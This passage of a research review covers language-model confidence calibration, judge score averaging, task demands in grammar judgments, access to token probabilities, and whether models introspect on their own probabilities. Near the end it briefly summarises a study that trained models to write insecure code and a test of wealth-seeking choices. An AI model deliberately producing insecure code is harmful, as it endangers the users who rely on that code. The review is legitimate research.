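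Reasoning before answering often makes a model's stated confidence more accurate. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with versions that don't reason at length, on six sets of questions. The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, GLM-Z1 and its non-reasoning counterpart GLM-4 had similar accuracy (82.4% and 81.4%), but GLM-Z1 had a lower calibration error (0.029 against 0.084) and a higher AUC (0.777 against 0.675). Greater knowledge of trivia can't explain much of this difference, so the reasoning probably helped the model assess its answers.

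More reasoning doesn't always help. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), models became more overconfident about climate science statements as their reasoning budget grew. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with standard effort, but worsened to 0.121 with high effort. It also matters when the model states its confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that before reasoning, a model can only estimate whether it will solve the problem, whereas afterward it can assess a particular answer.

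### How the prompt changes the comparison

To compare a model's stated confidence with the probability of its answer, researchers have to choose what text comes before the answer when they measure that probability. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) show that this choice can determine which measure performs better. They had five open instruction-tuned models answer questions from four datasets and state their confidence. They then measured the probability of the same answers twice, once after the question alone and once after the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a confidence level. To keep length from lowering an answer's score, they took the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

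| Measure | Average value | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Not given | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Answer probability, question alone | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Answer probability, original prompt | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence has a higher AUC than the first version of answer probability, which is measured after the question alone, but a lower AUC than the second. A simple rescaling can't explain the difference between the two versions, because it would not change AUC. The models' answers and their correctness were also the same throughout, so the first version's low AUC reflects a poor measurement.

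Stated confidence also depended on wording. When Kim and Kang supplied a correct answer in its standard form, the models rated it 11 percentage points higher than another correct form of the same answer, but only about 6 points higher than a plausible wrong answer. A true answer in unusual words can therefore get a low score even from a measure that doesn't use the answer's probability.

### Confident errors

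All four measures can be high for a false answer. A model that has learned a myth as fact may repeat it in most samples and endorse it when asked. In Meyer and colleagues' test, four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight appeared again in all three extra samples.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) studied this problem with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples on 77% of questions, and that answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate overall, although its samples agreed less. Agreement predicted correctness only weakly for both models.

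A model can be confidently wrong even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. *HACK* (2025) examined wrong answers to questions for which the models had the necessary knowledge. The models gave 9% to 43% of these answers with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that existing methods for reducing false answers do little about these confident errors.

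Confidence also tends to be less informative on hard questions. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) tested seven models on the same multiple-choice questions in English and in 16 African languages. The AUC of the option probabilities was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. The gap almost disappeared when Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy in English matched accuracy in the African languages. Models answered more than 90% of Meyer and colleagues' trivia questions correctly, so the high AUCs on those questions may not carry over to harder subjects.

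### Grading other texts

Developers often use a language model as a judge to score texts written by other models. As with the ratings of academic research described earlier, the scores become more precise when researchers average the possible scores, weighting each by its probability. A judge may write 7 for two texts even though its weighted averages for them are 7.4 and 6.6.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the most probable score with the average on pairs of responses for which people had chosen the better one. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 such pairs, when the judge scored each response separately on a scale from 1 to 9. A tie earned half a point.

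| Judge | Most probable score | Average score | Most probable score, after reasoning | Average score, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 60.4% | 63.8% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 64.3% | 64.6% |

Breaking ties accounts for most of the benefit. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and the better response had the higher average score in 72% of those. A tie counts as half a point, so replacing it with 0.72 on 17% of the pairs adds 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points gained. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of the 7.1 points. The judges' probabilities often reflected a difference between the responses that their written scores were too coarse to show.

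Reasoning reduced the advantage of averaging because it narrowed the judges' distributions. Once a judge has written an argument for a particular score, it assigns little probability to the others. Reasoning did help most of the smaller judges when they chose the better of two responses instead of scoring each one.

Later work supports using the whole distribution. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that averaging over it usually works better than using the single written score, though the best range of scores varied with the judge and the dataset. For yes/no verdicts, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) recommends comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", because the verdict alone discards most of the information about which answers are better.

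Written scores are least useful when a judge gives almost every answer the same score. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen3 models scored proposed solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10, and most of their scores were close to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used much more of the scale, which made the solutions easier to rank.

The same averaging can make stated confidence more precise. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has a model begin its confidence with "0." and averages the possible next digits, weighted by their probabilities. A model that splits its probability between "5" and "8" therefore gets a confidence between 0.5 and 0.8.

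## Task demands, model size and instruction tuning

Prompted judgments have generally been poor in small models and good in several large ones. Developmental psychology offers a possible explanation. A child may fail a test despite having the ability it is meant to measure, because the test also requires the child to understand the question, remember all of it and hold back a first response. Psychologists call these extra requirements task demands. For example, infants aged six to nine months look toward an object when someone names it, although they can't yet talk. A researcher who tested them only on speech would wrongly conclude that they understood no words.

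A test with lower task demands isn't necessarily easier. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder for a child, but the test still measures only arithmetic. Putting the same sum into a story adds a task demand, because the child also has to understand the story.

### Hu and Frank's experiments

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied this idea to language models. Small models should do equally badly on every kind of test if they simply know less, but especially badly on more demanding tests if task demands hold them back. In the second case, this "demand gap" should shrink as models become more capable.

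They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families, on four abilities.

| Ability | Example | Less demanding test | More demanding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Fill in the last cell of a grid of digits | Compare the probabilities of possible answers | Have the model write the answer |
| Reflective reasoning | A chair and a coat cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. What does the coat cost? | Compare the probabilities of the right answer ($1.50) and the tempting one ($3) | Have the model write the answer |
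| Word prediction | Supply the last word of a short passage | Probability of the word after the passage | Probability of the word after a question about what comes next |
| Grammaticality | "Rachelle had bought that chair" / "that chairs" | Compare string probabilities | Ask whether sentence 1 or 2 is more grammatical |

One grid has the rows 593, 892, 197 and 847, 143, 542, followed by 122, 527 and a blank. The middle digit is the same throughout each row, and the first and last digits take the same three values in every row, so the answer is 823. Hu and Frank call the less demanding test in the top two rows of the table "forced choice", but unlike the forced-choice prompts described earlier, it does not show the model the options.

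For three of the abilities, they measured the gap in log odds. With *a* for accuracy on the less demanding test and *b* for accuracy on the more demanding one,

gap = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(b / (1 − b))

This scale gives more weight to differences near 100%. Scores of 80% and 60% are 0.98 apart, while scores of 95% and 85% are 1.21 apart. A gap that shrinks on this scale therefore can't be explained only by both scores approaching 100%.

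The less demanding tests generally gave better results, and the gap tended to shrink with model size for all four abilities. The effect of size was statistically significant for all of them except reflective reasoning, though only just for grammaticality (p = 0.046). On reflective reasoning, larger models did no better because they strongly preferred the tempting answers.

Training had a similar effect. Hu and Frank compared ten versions of OLMo 7B saved at different points in training. Direct word prediction improved quickly and then leveled off, while prompted word prediction kept improving. On the digit grids, too, progress appeared earlier in probability comparisons than in written answers.

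The evidence on grammaticality is the weakest. The Pythia and OLMo models stayed close to chance on the prompt at every size, so their gap hardly changed. Hu and Frank used only one prompt and scored the two sentence orders separately, so a general preference for answering "1" or "2" could have hidden some knowledge. Combining the two orders, as Pasternak did, might have revealed that knowledge and narrowed the gap.

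A shrinking gap also doesn't prove that larger models are merely better at handling prompts. They may have learned more from texts about grammar, which would help them answer questions about sentences without changing the probabilities they assign to those sentences.

### Why an easy task for people can be hard for a model

How demanding a task is depends on who is doing it, so Leivada and colleagues' objection that judging sentences is extremely easy for people does not show that it is easy for a language model. Hu and Frank consider a test undemanding for a model if it resembles the model's training, as measuring token probabilities does, or if it limits the possible answers. People can easily say whether a sentence sounds right but could not state the probability of its next word to three decimal places, while the reverse is true of a base model.

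The same point limits the comparison with children. Speaking is hard for infants partly because they have to plan movements, which a language model doesn't do. Hu and Frank acknowledge this and give a different reason why writing an answer may be harder for a model than ranking the options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.04 and each wrong option 0.01, with the rest spread over other text. It ranks the options correctly but will rarely write the right one. They also mention a study by West and colleagues in which models were better at producing answers than at choosing them, and suggest that its wrong options may have been unusually hard to reject.

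Hu and Frank decided beforehand which tests were more demanding and predicted how the performance gap between them would change. This kept them from using task demands to explain whichever test a model happened to fail. But their account predicts only that the gap will shrink toward zero as models improve. If prompted judgments become better than string probabilities, task demands alone can't explain it.

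### When prompting does better

White and Arase found such a reversal when they scored the FreqBLiMP sentence pairs by string probability, by template and by comparing yes/no answers. The table gives average accuracy over pairs with common, rare and very rare words.

| Model | String probability | Template | Yes/no, compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, base | 77.3% | 78.8% | 52.9% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 78.1% | 80.7% | 73.0% |
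| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 77.9% | 79.5% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 74.9% | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B, base | 77.4% | 80.0% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 75.3% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, base | 76.6% | 79.5% | 85.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, tuned | 58.9% | 66.2% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, tuned | 76.4% | 81.1% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, tuned | 75.2% | 78.0% | 87.2% |

The smallest Gemma model fits Hu and Frank's account. It did well when measured by string probability, but its P("Yes") averaged at most one percentage point higher for the good sentence than for the bad one. In the largest Qwen model, yes/no answers scored 9.3 points higher than string probability.

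String probability was no more accurate in the larger base models than in the smaller ones, with differences of 1.3 points or less within each family. The reversal among base models therefore comes from the larger models' better answers to the prompt.

Size alone doesn't determine when yes/no answers start to do better than string probability. They already did better in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but not in the Mistral model of the same size. By contrast, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) reports a crossover at around 70 billion parameters.

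The prompt may also matter. The base version of Llama 3 70B scored only 73.6% on yes/no questions in the study by Ide and colleagues, 9.1 points below Llama 3.1 70B in the table. Ide and colleagues put the instruction to answer "Yes" or "No" before the sentence, while White and Arase put it after the sentence, immediately before the answer. The later placement may have made the instruction easier for a base model to follow, but the two studies also used different sentences and versions of Llama.

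Which method did better also depended on the rule being tested. On pairs with common words, six base models averaged 73.3% by string probability and 93.1% by yes/no on the rule about which verbs can describe causing something to happen ("melt" can, but "arrive" can't). On one kind of question formation, they averaged 94.2% by string probability and 80.2% by yes/no.

The most extreme case was the base version of Gemma 4 31B on a test of ellipsis. When White and Arase replaced common words with very rare ones, the model's accuracy by string probability fell from 60.9% to 37.5%, well below chance, while its yes/no accuracy stayed at about 92%. A researcher who looked only at string probabilities would have concluded that the model had not learned the ellipsis rule.

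Despite these scores, a base model's verdicts on single sentences may be unreliable. In base Qwen2.5 72B, P("Yes") differed by an average of only about 11 percentage points between the good and bad sentences, and a general bias toward one answer could easily outweigh that difference.

### How tuning changes the two measures

White and Arase write that instruction tuning consistently lowers accuracy measured by string probability, but in their results the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 75.3% to 76.4%. It fell by 0.6 points on pairs with common words and rose by 2.6 points on pairs with very rare words.

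Gemma's drop of 18.5 points is also unusual. Qwen2.5 72B lost 1.4 points. In Ide and colleagues' tests, instruction tuning lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.5 points in English. In Chinese, Llama 3 lost 2.8 points, Yi-1.5 lost 1.5, and Qwen2 did not change.

Instruction tuning improved prompted judgments in all three of the large models that White and Arase compared, by 1.3 to 7.2 points. The answers also became more decisive. The average difference in P("Yes") between good and bad sentences rose from about 7 to 43 percentage points in Gemma, from 10 to 33 in Llama and from 11 to 21 in Qwen. Tuning can make models overconfident, so the larger differences do not necessarily reflect greater knowledge.

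Tuning doesn't always improve a model's answers to prompts, however. The tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 78.7% on yes/no questions, which White and Arase call a modest improvement on its 73.9% by string probability. The base version scored 81.7% on the questions and 77.9% by string probability, so tuning appears to have made this model worse by both measures.

Instruction tuning might move the two measures in opposite directions. Practice at following instructions should improve a model's answers to prompts, but tuning does little to keep its predictions of other text accurate.

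In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) confirmed that models tuned with human feedback become worse at predicting arbitrary documents. They propose that these models plan long answers around phrases that recur across answers to the same prompt, which makes the models worse at predicting text without those phrases. This explanation concerns long texts, and it's unclear whether it applies to a six-word test sentence.

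White and Arase suggest instead that the probability of a sentence on its own may reflect a tuned model's preference for dialogue. A chat model normally receives a user's message first, so a sentence with nothing before it is an unusual input. Such a sentence can also be hard for an untuned model to predict. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports that base models from three families assigned a lower average log probability to users' prompts on their own than to responses that followed a prompt.

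Worse prediction lowers accuracy on minimal pairs only if it affects the two sentences differently, and Gemma's results suggest that it does. The good sentence's average advantage in log probability fell only from 2.8 in the base version to 2.3 in the tuned version, a small drop for such a large loss of accuracy. The advantage must therefore vary much more from pair to pair in the tuned version. If it followed a bell curve, its standard deviation would have risen from about 4 to about 10. Influences unrelated to the grammatical contrast seem to have become much stronger.

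The template results partly test White and Arase's suggestion. Introducing the sentence raised accuracy by 7.3 points for the tuned Gemma model and 2.6 points for the base version. But the tuned model still scored 13.8 points below the base version with the same template, so the lack of an introduction explains only part of the loss. To isolate the cause, researchers could score the same pairs with and without a chat format after each stage of tuning.

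*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), a multilingual benchmark that uses string probabilities, notes that researchers still disagree about how best to test tuned models on minimal pairs.

### Judgments after written reasoning

Reasoning through a question step by step in writing might help a model meet the demands of a prompt. Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Explain-then-Process*, tested this on 20 difficult BLiMP paradigms, using forced choice with the sentences in different orders. They also gave the models a beginner's explanation of the relevant rule, written by OpenAI's o1 model.

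| Model | Answer only | After reasoning | With explanation | With explanation and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.9% | 62.7% | 72.5% | 78.4% |
| Claude Haiku | 61.2% | 72.0% | 67.3% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4o | 78.0% | 84.9% | 89.7% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.8% | 80.3% | 92.2% | 95.2% |

Reasoning alone helped Haiku and GPT-4o, made little difference to Sonnet and made GPT-3.5 worse. It could also reinforce an error, as with the Chinese rule that the question particle "ma" can't appear in a question with "haishi" ("or"). After reasoning, accuracy on this rule fell from 92.7% to 82.7% for GPT-4o and from 46.0% to 31.3% for Haiku, but rose from 60.0% to 100% for Sonnet.

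An English example shows how reasoning can mislead a model. "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes" is acceptable, but "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes" is not, because "ever" must be in the part of the sentence that "only" applies to. Sonnet paraphrased both sentences, judged both grammatical and chose the unacceptable one as clearer. Scheinberg and colleagues suspect that the paraphrase hid the position of "only".

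Explanations helped because of their content. With an explanation of an unrelated rule, GPT-4o scored 75.8%, slightly below its score with no explanation. Sonnet's score also rose from 79.8% to 90.3% when it was given an explanation it had generated itself, which suggests that it already encoded information it wasn't using.

However, the request for an explanation named the rule and included labeled examples of good and bad sentences, so the model learned which contrast the test was about. Three labeled examples in the prompt, without any explanation, raised Sonnet's score to 97.3% and GPT-4o's to 94.5%. Some of the original errors may therefore reflect uncertainty about what the researchers were asking. Scheinberg and colleagues didn't measure string probabilities, so their results can't show whether reasoned judgments are better than direct measurement.

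Reasoning also helps models understand complex sentences. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested Claude on questions about center-embedded sentences. For implausible sentences at the highest level of complexity, reasoning raised accuracy by 48.9 percentage points on easy questions and 45.2 points on hard ones. Even with reasoning, Claude answered only about 60% of the hard questions correctly at that level.

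When a model reasons before answering, a correct judgment may come from a very different process than a speaker's immediate reaction. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 often wrote about 1,000 tokens, and sometimes about 3,000, before answering questions about simple control sentences, which English speakers can judge without explicit analysis.

Models may also reason when researchers think they have prevented it. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open models to answer without showing any working, but the models still wrote long answers a third of the time. To force a direct answer, Ariel and colleagues began the reply themselves and cut the reply off after a few words.

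With reasoning, the most accurate of 36 models scored only 2.7 points higher than when it was asked to answer directly, but 16.0 points higher than when its answer was forced. Studies that read P("Yes") at a fixed position, as White and Arase did, also don't let the model reason first, so their results aren't directly comparable with judgments taken from written replies.

### Access to token probabilities

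Most comparisons of string probabilities with prompted judgments in larger models use open models, because companies restrict access to the probabilities from their commercial models. Companies have tightened these restrictions for reasoning models.

In July 2025, Google introduced a feature on Vertex AI that showed the probability of each token Gemini chose and of its top alternatives (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). A year later, the developer J_Kvt reported on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that the feature still worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. The reply was that Google intentionally no longer provides these probabilities for the Gemini 3 series.

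OpenAI's policy depends on whether the model reasons. Its reference page, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, covers models up to GPT-6 Astra and warns that newer reasoning models may not support every setting. Users on the company's forum give more detail:

- *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* includes a user's report that no reasoning model has provided token probabilities since o1-preview.
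- *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* gives the error message for GPT-5 models, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."
- *GPT-5.1/5.2* describes an exception. With reasoning switched off, these two models returned probabilities for the tokens they wrote, but not when the user also required a fixed output format.

GPT-4o, whose score probabilities researchers have used to compare texts, was still on OpenAI's list of models in October 2026.

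Even when a service provides probabilities, they may cover only the tokens the model writes and a few alternatives. This can be enough to compare "Yes" with "No", but not to compute the string probability of a sentence a researcher supplies. In that case, researchers can't check whether a commercial model's prompted judgments are better than its string probabilities. They also can't measure how tuning changed those probabilities without access to the base model.

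Repeated sampling can replace some of the missing information. Asking a model the same question 100 times and counting the answers estimates P("Yes") to within about ten percentage points. But sampling is impractical for estimating the probability of a whole sentence. At its invented probability of one in two million, "The keys are here" would appear on average once in two million samples, and most sentences are far less probable.

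## Do models consult their own probabilities when they judge?

In some large models, prompted judgments of grammar are more accurate than string probabilities, so those judgments can't simply repeat the probabilities. Whether a judgment is accurate is a separate question from whether it agrees with the model's probabilities or is caused by them. A judgment is accurate if it matches the correct answer. It agrees with the probabilities if both favor the same sentence, right or wrong. The probabilities cause the judgment if changing them would change it.

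Suppose a model assigns "The keys to the cabinet are here" a higher probability than the version with "is", and also picks it when asked which is better English. The judgment is correct and matches the probabilities, but the model may have based it on something else, such as explanations of subject-verb agreement in its training text. The judgment and the probabilities could both reflect English grammar without either affecting the other.

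A model's judgment is a report on its own probabilities only if the model reaches it through privileged access to its own internal state. Researchers call this introspection. The design of language models doesn't rule it out. As a model processes a sentence quoted in a prompt, it computes internal states that help predict each next token, and its later computations can draw on many of these states. But it doesn't pass on the finished probabilities, so it would have to recover that information from the states computed before them.

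### Comparing a model with its near-twins

Models trained on similar text learn similar things, so if model A's judgments match A's probabilities, they will probably match model B's too. Because a model is more similar to itself than to any other, its judgments should match its own probabilities best even if it doesn't consult them when judging. Song and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's judgments match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

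The study covered 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral families. None had extra training for the task. The OLMo models were especially useful because two sizes each came in three versions that differed only in the random seed that set the order of the training data. A fourth version of each size averaged the weights of these three.

For each sentence pair, Song and colleagues calculated two scores:

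direct preference = log P(good sentence) − log P(bad sentence)

prompted preference = log P(answer favoring the good sentence) − log P(answer favoring the bad one)

For forced-choice prompts, they averaged the second score over both sentence orders. For prompts that showed one sentence at a time, they took the difference between the scores for the good and bad sentences. Some of the eight prompts asked which sentence was grammatical. Others came closer to asking about the model's probabilities by asking which sentence it was more likely to produce.

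They also defined the similarity of two models in two ways. The first sorts pairs of models into categories: a model and itself, seed variants, the base and tuned versions of one model, other members of a family, and unrelated models. The second is the correlation between the two models' direct preferences, which involves no prompts. A regression then combined both definitions:

r(prompted A, direct B) = a + b × r(direct A, direct B) + c

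Here *r* is a correlation across sentence pairs, and *c* depends on the category and is zero when A and B are the same model. If models have privileged access, their judgments should fit their own probabilities better than similarity predicts, so *c* should be negative for the other categories.

The correlations in this example are invented.

| Model B | Similarity to A | A's judgments and B's probabilities, without privileged access | The same, with privileged access |
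|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Same family | 0.70 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Seed variant | 0.95 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| A itself | 1.00 | 0.200 | 0.300 |

In both the third and last columns, A's judgments fit its own probabilities better than the unrelated model's, so comparing only those two models would not show how the columns differ. In the third column, the correlation rises steadily with similarity, and A's own value is where the trend predicts. In the last column, A's own value is 0.10 above the trend. This jump is the same-model effect that Song and colleagues looked for.

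### Results for grammar and word prediction

The first experiment used 670 pairs from BLiMP and 378 from *Linguistic Inquiry* that differ by a single word. Every model scored above chance with both methods, although prompting was the less accurate method only in models below about 70 billion parameters. An inability to follow the prompts therefore can't fully explain the rest of the results.

Both methods were accurate, but they agreed only weakly about individual pairs. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.25. If each method were right on 85% of pairs and their errors were unrelated, they would choose the same sentence 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). With a kappa of 0.25, agreement would be a quarter of the way from that figure to 100%, or about 81%.

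Song and colleagues then looked for a same-model effect in 294 pairs, leaving out those on which nearly all the models agreed. Even within a single model, the correlation between prompted and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25.

The second experiment tested a simpler judgment, which of two words better continues a text. It had four sets of 1,000 items:

- Wikipedia sentences, which were probably in the training data
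- news sentences from October 2024, which probably were not
- nonsense made by replacing each word of a news sentence with another of the same part of speech
- random sequences of words

Models were nearly always right about the real sentences, so their preferences on them were necessarily similar. The nonsense and random sequences have no correct continuation, so preferences can differ more from model to model. The table gives the value of *c* for each kind of text.

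| Model B | Grammar | Wikipedia | News | Nonsense | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed variant | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| Base or tuned version | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| Same family | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.055 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Unrelated | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.070 | 0.079 | 0.089 |

All of these values are positive, whereas privileged access would have made them negative. The values in the first two rows don't differ significantly from zero, but those in the last two do, so a model's judgments fit the probabilities of more distant models better than similarity alone would predict. A separate analysis of the OLMo models also found no advantage for a model's own probabilities. The correlations between a model's judgments and its own probabilities differed from the correlations with the other OLMo models' probabilities by between −0.011 and 0.008.

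Song and colleagues conclude that prompted judgments contain real information about grammar, but that they found no evidence of privileged access behind it.

### What the null result can rule out

Pasternak points out that this conclusion rests on the absence of an effect. He also suggests that accurate judgments may draw on the knowledge a model uses to interpret its input, while string probability reflects the knowledge it uses to produce output. That would explain how a model could judge accurately without introspection.

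The test also has a weakness that comes from its own logic. Suppose A's judgments depend on A's probabilities, and otherwise only on influences that have nothing to do with B's. Then, if the relationships are linear,

r(prompted A, direct B) = r(prompted A, direct A) × r(direct A, direct B)

If model A's judgments correlate at 0.20 with its own probabilities, they should correlate at 0.19 with those of a seed variant whose similarity to A is 0.95, and at 0.10 with those of an unrelated model whose similarity is 0.5. The correlation rises linearly with similarity, with no jump when A's judgments are compared with its own probabilities. A model could therefore base its judgments on its own probabilities, with some noise, and still show no same-model effect.

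The slope of the line still provides some evidence. For grammar, the fitted equation gives a correlation of 0.13 both with a model's own probabilities and with those of an unrelated model whose similarity is 0.5. The formula above predicts only 0.07 for the unrelated model. The judgments must therefore share something with other models' probabilities that doesn't come through the model's own probabilities, most likely knowledge of which sentence is correct.

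For Wikipedia sentences, the equation gives 0.20 for an unrelated model with the same similarity, and the formula predicts 0.18, so the word-prediction results are much closer to what noisy access would produce. Neither experiment rules out that a model's own probabilities have some influence on its judgments.

Agreement between models can hide privileged information, which is information a model has about its own correctness that other models lack. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's hidden states whether it would answer a question correctly. Classifiers that used a different model's hidden states usually did about as well. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so information that predicted one model's success also predicted the other's.

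Ashuach and colleagues kept only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. The advantage on factual questions shows that the states contain some private information, but not that a model can use it to answer a prompt. Song and colleagues used a much weaker filter for grammar, keeping pairs on which as few as 5% of the models differed.

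### Models trained to predict their own answers

The best-known evidence for introspection comes from models with special training. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their own answers to hypothetical prompts. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its output would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". They also asked whether a model's answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

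Binder and colleagues trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, then tested it on kinds of prompts it had not been trained on. Before training, the models did about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer. After training, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

They also trained other models on the same facts about the first model. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. In the other direction, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. Even with more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving at about 35%.

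One result concerns how closely a model's predictions about its own answers match the probabilities of those answers. Suppose a model asked to name an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it predicts the second character of its answer perfectly, it should give "a" a probability of 70%. On a task like this, training Llama on its own behavior reduced the average error in its predictions from 23.0 to 8.7, while training it on another model's behavior reduced the error only to 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answers, so the models had not learned these probabilities from them. Llama improved less on other properties.

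Binder and colleagues also changed a model's behavior to see whether its predictions about itself would change too. They trained the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without including any questions about its new behavior. Where its answers changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. Changing the behavior comes closer to testing causation than measuring a correlation does.

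One proposed explanation is that the model simulates its answer internally and then works out the property in question. If so, the computation that normally produces the answer also causes the prediction. Simulation would also explain why the models failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Llama lost its advantage over GPT-4o on another task, predicting whether Llama would change its answer under a user's influence, where Llama scored 74.5% and GPT-4o scored 76.5%.

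As Song and colleagues summarize *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure code, and found that the models could then describe the behavior with statements like "The code I write is insecure".

Song and colleagues note that Binder and colleagues gave the models the same training examples but didn't otherwise control for how similar the models were. GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, and it may be easier for a model to learn about behavior that arises from its own representations. A better comparison would be between Llama and a version trained the same way from a different random seed. Song and colleagues also object that, in Betley and colleagues' study, the original training text may already have linked insecure code with descriptions of it, so a model could have learned the description without examining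 itself.

The objection to Binder and colleagues is stronger against their comparison between models than against their experiment with changed behavior, though even in that experiment, a very similar model might have changed in the same way after the same training. The two studies are compatible. Song and colleagues asked whether untrained models use their own probabilities when they judge language, while Binder and colleagues showed that training can improve a model's predictions of short answers.

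Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, takes the two sets of results together to suggest that a model predicts its own behavior better than other models do because it has access to its own learned abstractions. On this interpretation, the advantage doesn't show that the model is explicitly aware of its own processing.

### Newer tests

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that models can have privileged access for certain tasks under favorable conditions, but that this access is neither universal nor reliable. The answer depends largely on how introspection is defined. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) count a model's correct inference about its own temperature setting as a minimal case of introspection.

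Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with the example of a patient who reads a thermometer and reports that he has a fever. His report is correct and his temperature caused it, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. For a report to count as introspection, they require that the process producing it be more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

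In one experiment, four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence at various temperatures and then said whether the setting was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. In a second experiment, they were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and no better than chance at either.

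A model with access to its own probabilities should have had an advantage here, because sampling at a high temperature picks more tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The models instead seem to have relied on what they had learned about the style of high-temperature text.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result for models without special training. The tasks included predicting a particular word of an answer before writing it and predicting a choice in an ethical dilemma. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But this comparison doesn't control for similarity between models as Song and colleagues' did, so the advantage could come from privileged access or from each model being the one most similar to itself.

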